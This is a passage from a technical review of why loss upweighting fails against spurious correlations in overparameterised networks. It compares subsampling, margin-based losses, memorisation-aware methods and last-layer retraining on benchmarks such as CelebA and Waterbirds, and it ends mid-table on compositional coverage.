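In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on real photographs. They trained ResNet-10, a small image network, on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96, upweighting the rare groups each time. The narrowest network's worst-group accuracy was 87.6% on training faces and 74.4% on test faces. The wide networks classified every training face correctly, but their worst-group test accuracy fell below 40%.

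For Waterbirds, they passed the photographs through a fixed network and trained a logistic regression on random combinations of its features. The best model used 90 combinations and reached 73.4% accuracy on the worst group. Models large enough to fit every training example reached 57.6% at most. On both datasets, average accuracy improved with model size.

Subsampling reversed the effect of network size on worst-group accuracy. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9% on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best upweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, had nearly the same average accuracy (88.7%) but reached only 74.4% on the worst group.

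### Why weights lose their effect

The explanation begins with separable data, meaning data that some linear boundary divides without error. Call an example's score times its label its margin $m$. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is large. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent without regularisation keeps enlarging the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps

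$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The direction $\hat w$ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Training ends up there because $e^{-m}$ shrinks fastest for the examples far from the boundary. Eventually only the nearest ones contribute to the gradient.

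Multiplying an example's loss by $c$ turns $e^{-m}$ into $c\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log c)}$. Giving blond men a weight of 29 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\log 29$, or about 3.4, from their margins. This shift stays fixed while all the margins grow without limit, so its relative effect disappears. The definition of $\hat w$ contains no weights. Copying an example only repeats an existing condition, but deleting one removes a condition and can move the boundary.

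A small drawing shows the difference. The letters x and o are the two labels, and capitals mark the rare pairings.

```
shortcut +1         O        \        x     x     x
                               \
                                 \
shortcut -1   o     o     o        \        X
core         -3    -2    -1     0     1     2     3
```

The sign of the core feature always gives the right label, but the maximum-margin boundary also depends on the shortcut. The o examples mirror the x examples, so two conditions determine the weights $w_c$ on the core feature and $w_s$ on the shortcut. The nearest common x requires $w_c+w_s\ge1$, and the rare X requires $2w_c-w_s\ge1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_c=2/3$ and $w_s=1/3$. This classifier mislabels any new X whose core value is between 0 and 0.5.

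Repeating each rare example a thousand times changes neither condition, so the boundary stays the same. Subsampling instead keeps one common x and its mirror image. If the x at 2 remains, the solution is $w_c=1/2$ and $w_s=0$, and the boundary is vertical. If the x at 1 remains, the boundary leans as before, and if the x at 3 remains, it leans equally far the other way. Subsampling therefore removes the lean on average, but not in every draw.

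Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers linear classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether deep networks behave similarly. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, with 5,000 photographs of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected its predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs the share of images it classified as dogs showed no clear relation to the weights. Models with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while models that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation. Subsampling one class did change the predictions, and weights did not undo that change.

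Byrd and Lipton also found exceptions. Weight decay restored some of the effect of weighting, as the theory suggests, because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the margins and made no difference. Weighting also kept some effect in residual networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals. They could not explain this, and it matters here because the ResNets in most CelebA and Waterbirds experiments use batch normalisation. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect fades. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises their result as showing that weighting the usual losses doesn't change the final model but can speed up training on imbalanced data.

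### Geometric and statistical skews

The boundary in the drawing leans because the common examples come closer to it than the rare ones do. If every example had a core value of exactly 1 or −1, the maximum-margin boundary would be vertical however rare the exceptions were. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) used this four-point case to separate two causes of failure.

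They call the first a geometric skew. On digit and object images, they found that fitting more examples takes a classifier with a larger norm, probably because a larger sample includes harder cases. Let $r$ be the norm needed to fit only the rare examples with the core feature, divided by the norm needed to fit all examples that way. When $r$ is small, it is cheaper to handle the common examples with the shortcut and use the core feature only for the exceptions. For a shortcut with values of $\pm1$, they prove that its weight satisfies

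$$1-2\sqrt r\ \le\ w_s\ \le\ \frac1r-1 .$$

Reversing the shortcut on an example lowers its margin by $2w_s$, so $w_s$ above 0.5 is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. The lower bound guarantees such a weight only when $r$ is below 1/16, so for milder skews failure is possible under the theorem but not guaranteed.

The second cause is a statistical skew, which comes from the path of training rather than its end point. At the start, all examples have similar losses, and a first step pushes the shortcut weight in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of examples on which shortcut and label agree. Later steps remove this weight very slowly. For data without a geometric skew, the shortcut's share of the score after $t$ steps is at most proportional to

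$$\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\log t}.$$

With $p=0.95$ the numerator is 2.94, equal to the shortcut term a perfect learner would add on data with a 95% skew. Here the shortcut term appears even though the core feature is perfect, and it shrinks only with the logarithm of training time.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one where the shortcut agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the skewed set relied more on the shortcut, both on digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Repetition therefore affects what real networks learn in finite time. By the same reasoning, oversampling the rare pairings should counter a statistical skew, although it cannot remove a geometric one.

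### Why discarding data can help

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) uses the tails of the data to explain why discarding good data, which normally makes a classifier worse, can reduce its error on the worst-performing group. A maximum-margin boundary depends only on the most extreme examples of each group, and a larger sample from a distribution with tails has more extreme ones. Waterbirds, for example, has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. The largest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.3 for 56 draws. The large group therefore extends further towards the other class and pushes the boundary towards the small group. Cutting both groups to 56 examples restores the symmetry.

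If the distribution has no tails, the large group has no such advantage. Fifty-six uniform draws already come within about 2% of the edge of the range, so thousands more hardly extend the range the sample covers. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that in this case the boundary learned from the full data converges to one that depends only on the core feature, and subsampling brings no benefit.

Their experiments are consistent with this account but don't test it closely. Refitting the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 on a balanced subsample raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they kept only the four strongest directions in the features, and the groups had visible tails along those directions. But they compared against ordinary training rather than a weighted model trained equally long, so the gain could come from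 balance itself. The paper says only that tails might contribute to the success of subsampling.

### Signs of memorisation in trained networks

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, looked for memorisation directly in a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA. For each of 100 blond men and 100 other faces, they switched off the most important neurons one after another until the prediction changed. Predictions for blond men changed after fewer neurons were switched off, and switching off those neurons harmed predictions on the rest of the training set less. In about 75% of cases, switching off the neurons identified for a blond man also raised worst-group accuracy on the test faces.

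The number of removals is weak evidence on its own, since a prediction that was barely right would also change after few removals. The improvement on test faces is more informative, because it shows that the neurons were hurting performance.

Bayat and colleagues measured self-influence, the difference between the probability a model gives an example's correct label when it has trained on that example and when it has not. On Waterbirds, an ordinarily trained model had higher self-influence scores for the rare groups. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the scores don't show whether the network stored the photographs through irrelevant details.

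### Regularisation and group-dependent margins

If upweighting loses its effect because margins grow without limit, one remedy is to limit the margins. Sagawa and colleagues retrained their wide CelebA networks with weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.0001. The networks could no longer fit every training face, and upweighting then gave much better worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy. A small network still gave the best result on CelebA, though larger models did better on Waterbirds. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the weighting then depends on the amount of weight decay, a seemingly unrelated setting, and that nobody has a principled way to choose one to suit the other.

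Another remedy changes the loss so that it asks for a larger margin on rare examples. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyse the vector-scaling loss, which for group $g$ is

$$\ell=\omega_g\log\!\left(1+e^{-\Delta_g m+\iota_g}\right).$$

Long training cancels the weight $\omega_g$ and the added term $\iota_g$, because their effects are fixed. The factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin, so it keeps its effect as the margins grow. Halving $\Delta_g$ for a group doubles that group's target margin. In the drawing, this changes the rare X's condition to $2w_c-w_s\ge2$. The smallest weights are then $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$, so the boundary no longer leans, and no examples have been removed. Tripling the target margin instead would make the boundary lean the other way.

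Behnia and colleagues prove that a well-tuned version can make worst-group error very small at any degree of imbalance, if the core feature is at least as strong as the shortcut. They also show that purely additive adjustments can fail. Their guarantee is for linear classifiers on normally distributed data with more dimensions than the square of the number of examples, which would mean over 20 million dimensions for Waterbirds. The method also requires a group label for each training example.

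Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, encourage the same margin on every example, which doesn't require shortcut labels in the training data. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature has uniform margins, whereas one that also uses the shortcut has larger margins on common examples than on rare ones. They report that their method reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks.

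### Training that takes account of memorisation

Bayat and colleagues' own remedy, memorisation-aware training, uses predictions on examples that a helper network has not trained on. Two helpers each train on a random half of the data and then predict the labels of the other half. They cannot have memorised those examples, so their mistakes reveal where the shortcut misleads. The method converts the predictions into calibrated probabilities $p^{\text{ho}}$ and trains a new model on

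$$\ell\big(\operatorname{softmax}(f(x)+\log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot\mid x)),\,y\big).$$

If the calibrated probability of "waterbird" for a waterbird on land is only 5%, the added logarithms put the correct answer 2.9 behind, and the new model has to make up the difference with its own scores $f(x)$. For a waterbird on water with a probability of 95%, the correct answer starts 2.9 ahead, so the model gains little by learning the background again. After training, the model predicts from $f(x)$ alone. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

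| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | validation | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Memorisation-aware training | validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Group DRO with groups inferred by the helpers | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Memorisation-aware training | none | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |

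The method matches Group DRO without needing group labels in the training data, which is an advantage. But finding the rare examples, rather than adjusting the loss, may account for most of the gain, because Group DRO does about as well when it takes its groups from the same helpers, and does better on CivilComments. The shift is additive, so by the margin argument its effect should fade in a long training run. The published procedure stops training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set no longer improves.

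Nanfack and Belilovsky's method, FairDropout, lets the network memorise examples but confines the memorisation to neurons that can be removed later. At a chosen layer, every training example uses a shared fraction of the neurons, plus its own fixed random selection of the rest. The network can store details peculiar to one example in that selection. When the model is in use, FairDropout switches off all the neurons that aren't shared. On CelebA, the same trained network had a worst-group accuracy of about 45% with those neurons on and about 80% with them off.

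The next table compares it with methods that have no attribute labels, even for validation, again in percent. MetaShift contains photos of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays.

| Method | CelebA | MetaShift | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 82.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Class resampling | 74.1 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 67.5 |
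| FairDropout | 75.6 | 85.9 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 70.6 |

FairDropout beats ordinary training on all five datasets, but on CelebA its lead over class resampling is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With another setting held fixed, raising the share of general neurons from 20% to 50% lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 71.7% to 56.1%, well below that of ordinary training. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they have not tested the assumption that the general neurons memorise less.

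A newer method also subsamples, but chooses the examples deliberately. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, train one model to rely too heavily on the shortcut and a second to learn what the first leaves out. An example's accumulated losses in the two models give separate scores for how hard its shortcut and its core feature are to learn. Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds, selected by these scores without group labels, gave a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than ordinary training on the full set. They argue that a single score would work less well because the shortcut dominates the loss, which makes an easily recognised bird on the wrong background look like a hard example.

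### Networks that stop early

The main reply to this view is that many networks never reach the end point it describes. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the maximum-margin boundary shrinks only as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps would therefore take about a million steps. In Byrd and Lipton's own experiments, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights, but engineers typically fine-tune it for only three or four.

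Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that weighting the loss helps a network make progress on rare classes alongside common ones early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

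Their simplified mathematical model reproduces this order. The time it takes to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the table of training labels, and a class that is $R$ times as common produces distinctions about $\sqrt R$ times as strong. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency cancel this advantage, so the model learns everything at the same rate. The final state is the same with or without weights. This study concerns rare classes, but Fazla and Hashemi derive a similar condition for shortcuts. Their model learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's strength times $2\alpha-1$ exceeds the strength of the core feature, where $\alpha$ is the share of common examples. The product is zero when common and rare examples have equal shares, which suggests that oversampling can keep the model from learning the shortcut first.

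The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues is consistent with this reply. When they tuned the stopping times, oversampling did about as well as subsampling, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found a large difference between the two in networks that fitted all their training data. Repeating rare examples reliably fails only when training continues until the network has fitted all its data.

Early stopping can easily fail, however. Oversampling makes a network fit the rare training examples faster, and LaBonte and colleagues report that it can make worst-group accuracy collapse during the fine-tuning of pretrained models. Average accuracy barely reflects this collapse because the rare group is so small. Engineers who rely on early stopping therefore need validation examples of the rare pairing to know when to stop.

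## The view that the features are already there and only the last layer needs correcting

A third view is that a network can usually be corrected after training has finished, without relying on early stopping, because ordinary training already teaches it to recognise the core feature. On this view, the network fails on rare pairings only because its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

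ResNet-50 turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If some features respond mainly to the bird and others mainly to the background, retraining only the last layer's weights is enough.

### Evidence that networks learn the core feature

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on three versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often birds appeared on their matching backgrounds. They tested each network on ordinary photographs and on the same birds on plain grey backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

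| Training birds on matching backgrounds | Ordinary test photographs | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The last network was given no images of birds on the wrong background during this training, and it did very badly on such images. When the background was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

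Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a photograph was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The perfect learner's formula likewise adds a shift from the shortcut to a prediction from the core feature. If the two parts stay separate until the last layer, new weights there can remove the shift.

### Deep feature reweighting

The method that follows from this, deep feature reweighting, has five steps:

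1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the network and discard its last layer.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels and subsample them so that all groups are the same size.
4. Compute the frozen network's features for these examples and fit a logistic regression to them. An $\ell_1$ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
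5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. The next table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on the version of CivilComments that keeps the identity categories separate. The last two rows show variants that fit the last layer on balanced training examples instead of held-out ones.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
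|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Last layer fitted on training examples | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Same, with rare groups left out of step 1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

Deep feature reweighting beat Group DRO or came within 1.5 points of it on every dataset except MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by four to five points on three datasets and by less than one on MultiNLI. The result depended little on how well the first stage went. One Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy rose from 24.1% to 88.0% after the correction.

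The held-out set can be small. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 photographs each, so a sample balanced across the four groups contains 532. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men, which gives a balanced sample of 728 faces. The regularization penalty matters because there are more features than examples, and without it accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 87.7%.

However, much of the accuracy comes from these few examples alone. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, and fine-tuned all of it on only the balanced validation set. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, so the skewed training sets added only about four points. Most competing methods use the validation set only to choose settings, so comparisons with them somewhat favor deep feature reweighting.

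The last two rows of the table link this view to memorisation. On CelebA, fitting the last layer on faces that the network had already trained on gave 80.7%. Leaving blond men out of the first stage and using them only to fit the last layer gave 89.0%. A network that has trained on a rare example can give it features that a new example of the same kind would not get, so a last layer fitted to those features works poorly on new examples. Plots of the Waterbirds features show this mismatch.

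### Class balancing and automatic reweighting

Two variants fit the last layer without group labels. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) balanced only the classes in the held-out set. The table gives their worst-group accuracies in percent, with all identity categories in CivilComments merged into one.

| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
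|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it comes | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CivilComments, where the label is rare and the shortcut is weak. It has no effect on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced. CelebA needs both kinds of balancing.

A partly balanced set can still produce a large gain. LaBonte and colleagues started from a group-balanced set and replaced some of the rare examples with common ones of the same class. Across the four datasets, the first quarter of the rare examples produced 67% of the total improvement on average. On CelebA, that quarter is 23 blond men in a set of 368 faces.

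Automatic feature reweighting uses the network's own mistakes to adjust the balance. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trained a network on 80% of the training data and fitted the last layer on the other 20%, with a weight for each example of

$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_j)}.$$

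Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first-stage network assigned to the correct label, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$, and $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight poorly predicted examples get. With $\gamma=0$, the weights only balance the classes. With $\gamma=4.4$, an example whose correct label got a probability of 5% has about 52 times the weight of one in the same class whose correct label got 95%. A second penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

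On Waterbirds, that value of $\gamma$ gave each group between 15% and 31% of the total weight, and worst-group accuracy reached 90.4%. On CelebA it reached only 82.0%, because no value of $\gamma$ balanced the groups. The second-worst group is about 14 times as large as the group of blond men, so the larger group gets most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a neural network to find the best weights from the predictions and class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Weights based on the true groups raised worst-group accuracy to 86%.

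Both methods still benefit from some group labels to choose settings, but automatic reweighting needs very few. Five labelled photographs were enough to tune it on Waterbirds, while deep feature reweighting overfitted to the same five and did worse than ordinary training.

### The puzzle of unbalanced held-out data

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch" from splitting a training set at random, training a network on 95% of it and refitting the last layer on the remaining 5%, with the classes balanced both times. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on the whole set, and improved it on every dataset except MultiNLI. Both parts had the same skew between label and attribute, so it was unclear why refitting should help.

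In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that retraining helps by avoiding the effects of neural collapse, a process in which the features of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. Most waterbirds in training are on water, so the average waterbird has the features of a bird on water, and a last layer fitted to such averages would be biased. Held-out examples don't collapse, so refitting the last layer on them might lead to a maximum-margin boundary that ignores the background.

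To test this, Hill and colleagues measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse gives zero. An exact calculation for their image networks would have needed about 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace from random vectors, which took about 2.3 MiB.

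The evidence went against the hypothesis. On all four datasets, the measure fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off, and it hadn't approached zero after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other, whereas under real collapse they should have been far apart.

The results also failed to support the second half of the hypothesis. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted last layer was still some distance from the maximum-margin boundary. The smallest margin in a group was also a poor predictor of accuracy on that group, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

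### Group balance as the explanation

Hill and colleagues then varied the rare groups between 5% and 100% of the size of the common ones, in both the training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data fixed. The ordinarily trained networks used for comparison also received the held-out data, so refitting did not benefit from extra data.

Refitting gave substantial gains only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set. When it had worse balance, refitting lowered worst-group accuracy. The same pattern appeared on both image datasets with a Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network.

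They also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ordinary training and refitting as the group ratio changed. The correlations averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. They are weaker evidence than the direct comparison, because two accuracies can rise together while one stays far below the other.

The result also held without class balancing. Refitting on held-out data with the training set's skew either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by less than a standard deviation. The 2023 figures were already consistent with this. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.9% after refitting on unbalanced data, and the 88.0% on Waterbirds came from refitting on its evenly split validation set.

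Hill and colleagues attribute most of the free lunch to a weak baseline. The 2023 comparison used class oversampling, which can badly damage a fully trained network on CelebA and CivilComments, so refitting had a lot to repair. For Waterbirds, they credit the balanced validation set. That doesn't explain the gain LaBonte and colleagues reported when both parts came from the skewed training set, so a small part of the free lunch remains unexplained.

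This supports the view that balancing is the remedy, but only the last layer needs balanced data. The skewed data can train the features, and a few hundred balanced examples can set the last layer. On CelebA, class upweighting had left one network with very poor worst-group accuracy, and refitting its last layer with balanced classes brought it level with the best class-balanced network.

Hill and colleagues expect refitting methods without group labels to do roughly as well as deep feature reweighting at best, since they work by approximating group balance. Equal group sizes aren't always best, though. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, which fits the earlier evidence against equal shares on that dataset.

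### Features that the network never learned

A new last layer can only use the features the frozen network provides. On Waterbirds, many of these come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a last layer to ImageNet features without any training on the Waterbirds training set and reached 88.7%, about four points below the full method. When they instead trained the network from random weights, ordinary training reached 6.9% and refitting raised this to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, refitting reached 85.0% without pretraining. The claim that ordinary training learns the core feature is therefore much better supported for large datasets or pretrained networks than for small datasets without pretraining.

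A very strong shortcut can also prevent a network from learning the core feature well. In one test, small networks classified coloured handwritten digits, with varying correlation between colour and label. When colour was random, ordinary training reached 94.5% accuracy in the worst group. When colour matched the label in 95% of training examples, refitting the last layer reached 91.6%, but when colour always matched, refitting reached only 77.3%.

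Another test joined an easy image, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one that determined the label. When the easy image always matched the label in training, a new last layer could still accurately separate harder digits, and coats from dresses, but not cars from trucks. However, features from a network trained only on the 0s and 1s separated coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, about as well as features from the network that had trained on the clothing. Refitting the last layer can therefore succeed even when the network learned nothing about the core feature in the first stage.

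Networks trained on ImageNet show the same limit on a larger scale. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting only the last layer on images with altered textures raised that share to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

LaBonte and colleagues found a similar obstacle in text. When they fine-tuned the last layer on held-out examples that the network had misclassified, it sometimes could not fit those examples, with accuracy on them as low as 0% on MultiNLI. They take this as a sign that some errors cannot be corrected without changing the features. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no substantial theory of why networks learn both core features and shortcuts.

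### Wrong attribute labels in the held-out data

Deep feature reweighting also depends on accurate group labels, and even a low error rate can have a large effect. Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out examples have the common pairing and 50 have the rare one, and 5% of the attribute labels are wrong. The group labeled rare then contains about 48 common examples and about 48 rare ones, so a sample meant to be 50% rare is only about 25% rare.

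Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, work this out in general. If each rare group makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data and a fraction $p$ of the attribute labels are wrong, the apparent share is

$$\pi_0^{(p)}=(1-p)\,\pi_0+p\left(\tfrac12-\pi_0\right).$$

They prove that, for a simplified model with unlimited data, subsampling and upweighting lose worst-group accuracy equally as $p$ grows. At $p=1/2$ the labels carry no information, and both methods do no better than ordinary training.

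They then flipped attribute labels at random in real held-out sets and refitted the last layer. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for group subsampling and, for comparison, class subsampling, which ignores attribute labels.

| Dataset | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Class subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| MultiNLI | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
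| Waterbirds | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 |
| CivilComments | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 |

On MultiNLI, getting 10% of the group labels wrong removed nearly all the benefit of group balancing. On CelebA, accuracy fell more slowly, and group labels were better than none even when 20% were wrong. Errors made no difference on Waterbirds, whose held-out set is already balanced across backgrounds, or on CivilComments, where class balancing alone works as well as group balancing.

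Stromberg and colleagues conclude that ignoring attribute labels is safest if they may be noisy. Their method, which infers the rare examples without these labels, reached 83.5% on CelebA. Group subsampling did slightly better with 5% of the labels wrong and slightly worse with 10% wrong, so on CelebA the advice holds only for the higher error rates. The researchers chose all settings on a separate held-out set with correct labels, so an engineer whose held-out labels are also unreliable would probably score lower with either method.

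## The view that models need more kinds of combination, not more copies

All the remedies so far work with combinations that the dataset already contains. On a fourth view, the problem is the combinations that the dataset lacks. A copy of a photograph adds no information, and attributes combine in far too many ways to balance one by one. Training data should cover enough different combinations for a model to learn each attribute separately. The model could then handle a pairing that was rare or absent in its training data, because it would have learned both attributes.

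### How fast combinations multiply

Two attributes with $n$ values each have $n^2$ pairs of values, and $c$ such attributes have $n^c$ combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 pairs. Adding ten sizes, ten positions and ten backgrounds makes 100,000 combinations. CelebA records 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face, which gives 780 pairs of attributes and 3,120 pairings of their values. The 40 attributes have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, far more than the 162,770 faces in the training set.

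Collecting more data from the same source leaves most of the gaps open. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most of the table was empty. Plausible descriptions such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

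CelebA's training set already contains all four combinations of hair color and gender, so the argument applies only to variation within those groups. The 1,387 blond men show a limited range of ages, poses, haircuts and lighting, and repeating their photographs doesn't widen that range.

### Training on part of a grid

Uselis and colleagues tested the idea on images with two labelled attributes, such as shape and colour, with $n$ values each. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to predict both attributes, using $k$ combinations for each value ($nk$ in total), and tested it on the remaining $n(n-k)$. The training combinations followed a diagonal pattern across the grid of possible combinations, so every value was equally common. The images of each combination also varied in other ways, such as position or background. To give the network the best chance, the researchers chose when to stop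 training by its accuracy on the test combinations.

With three values per attribute and two combinations for each, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at recognising the digit fell by around 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy fell fairly little for at least one attribute. For orientation in a set of abstract shapes, it fell by only 3%. One would expect this pattern if the networks used the easier attribute as a shortcut to the harder one.

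Quadrupling the number of images of the same combinations helped little, and accuracy still fell by 60–80% on new combinations. However, this test used only one combination per value. If every square is red and every circle is blue, no number of such images can show whether "square" refers to the shape or the colour. Uselis and colleagues also ran a fairer test, with two combinations per value, on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, and more images didn't help there either.

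Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones. With 60,000 coloured-digit training images in both cases, accuracy was 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours and 95.1% when it appeared in eight. Accuracy also rose when the number of values $n$ grew and $k$ stayed fixed, even though this lowers coverage.

The networks' features went through three phases as coverage grew:

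| Combinations in training | Accuracy of a new linear classifier on the features | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

For the middle column, the researchers in effect retrained the last layer on examples of every combination, including those missing from the original training set. This works well at moderate coverage, in line with Kirichenko and colleagues' results, but it requires examples of combinations that the training set lacks. At the lowest coverage, the features are too poor for this to work well.

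### Features that add up

At high coverage, the features also become linearly factored, which means that the features of a combination are the sum of one vector for each attribute value:

$$u(\text{red},\text{square})=u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{square}} .$$

Here is a small example with two features, three colours and three shapes. Training covers two combinations for each value.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
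|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (4, 0) | not in training |
| Blue | not in training | (5, 3) | (3, 8) |
| Green | (4, 2) | not in training | (5, 6) |

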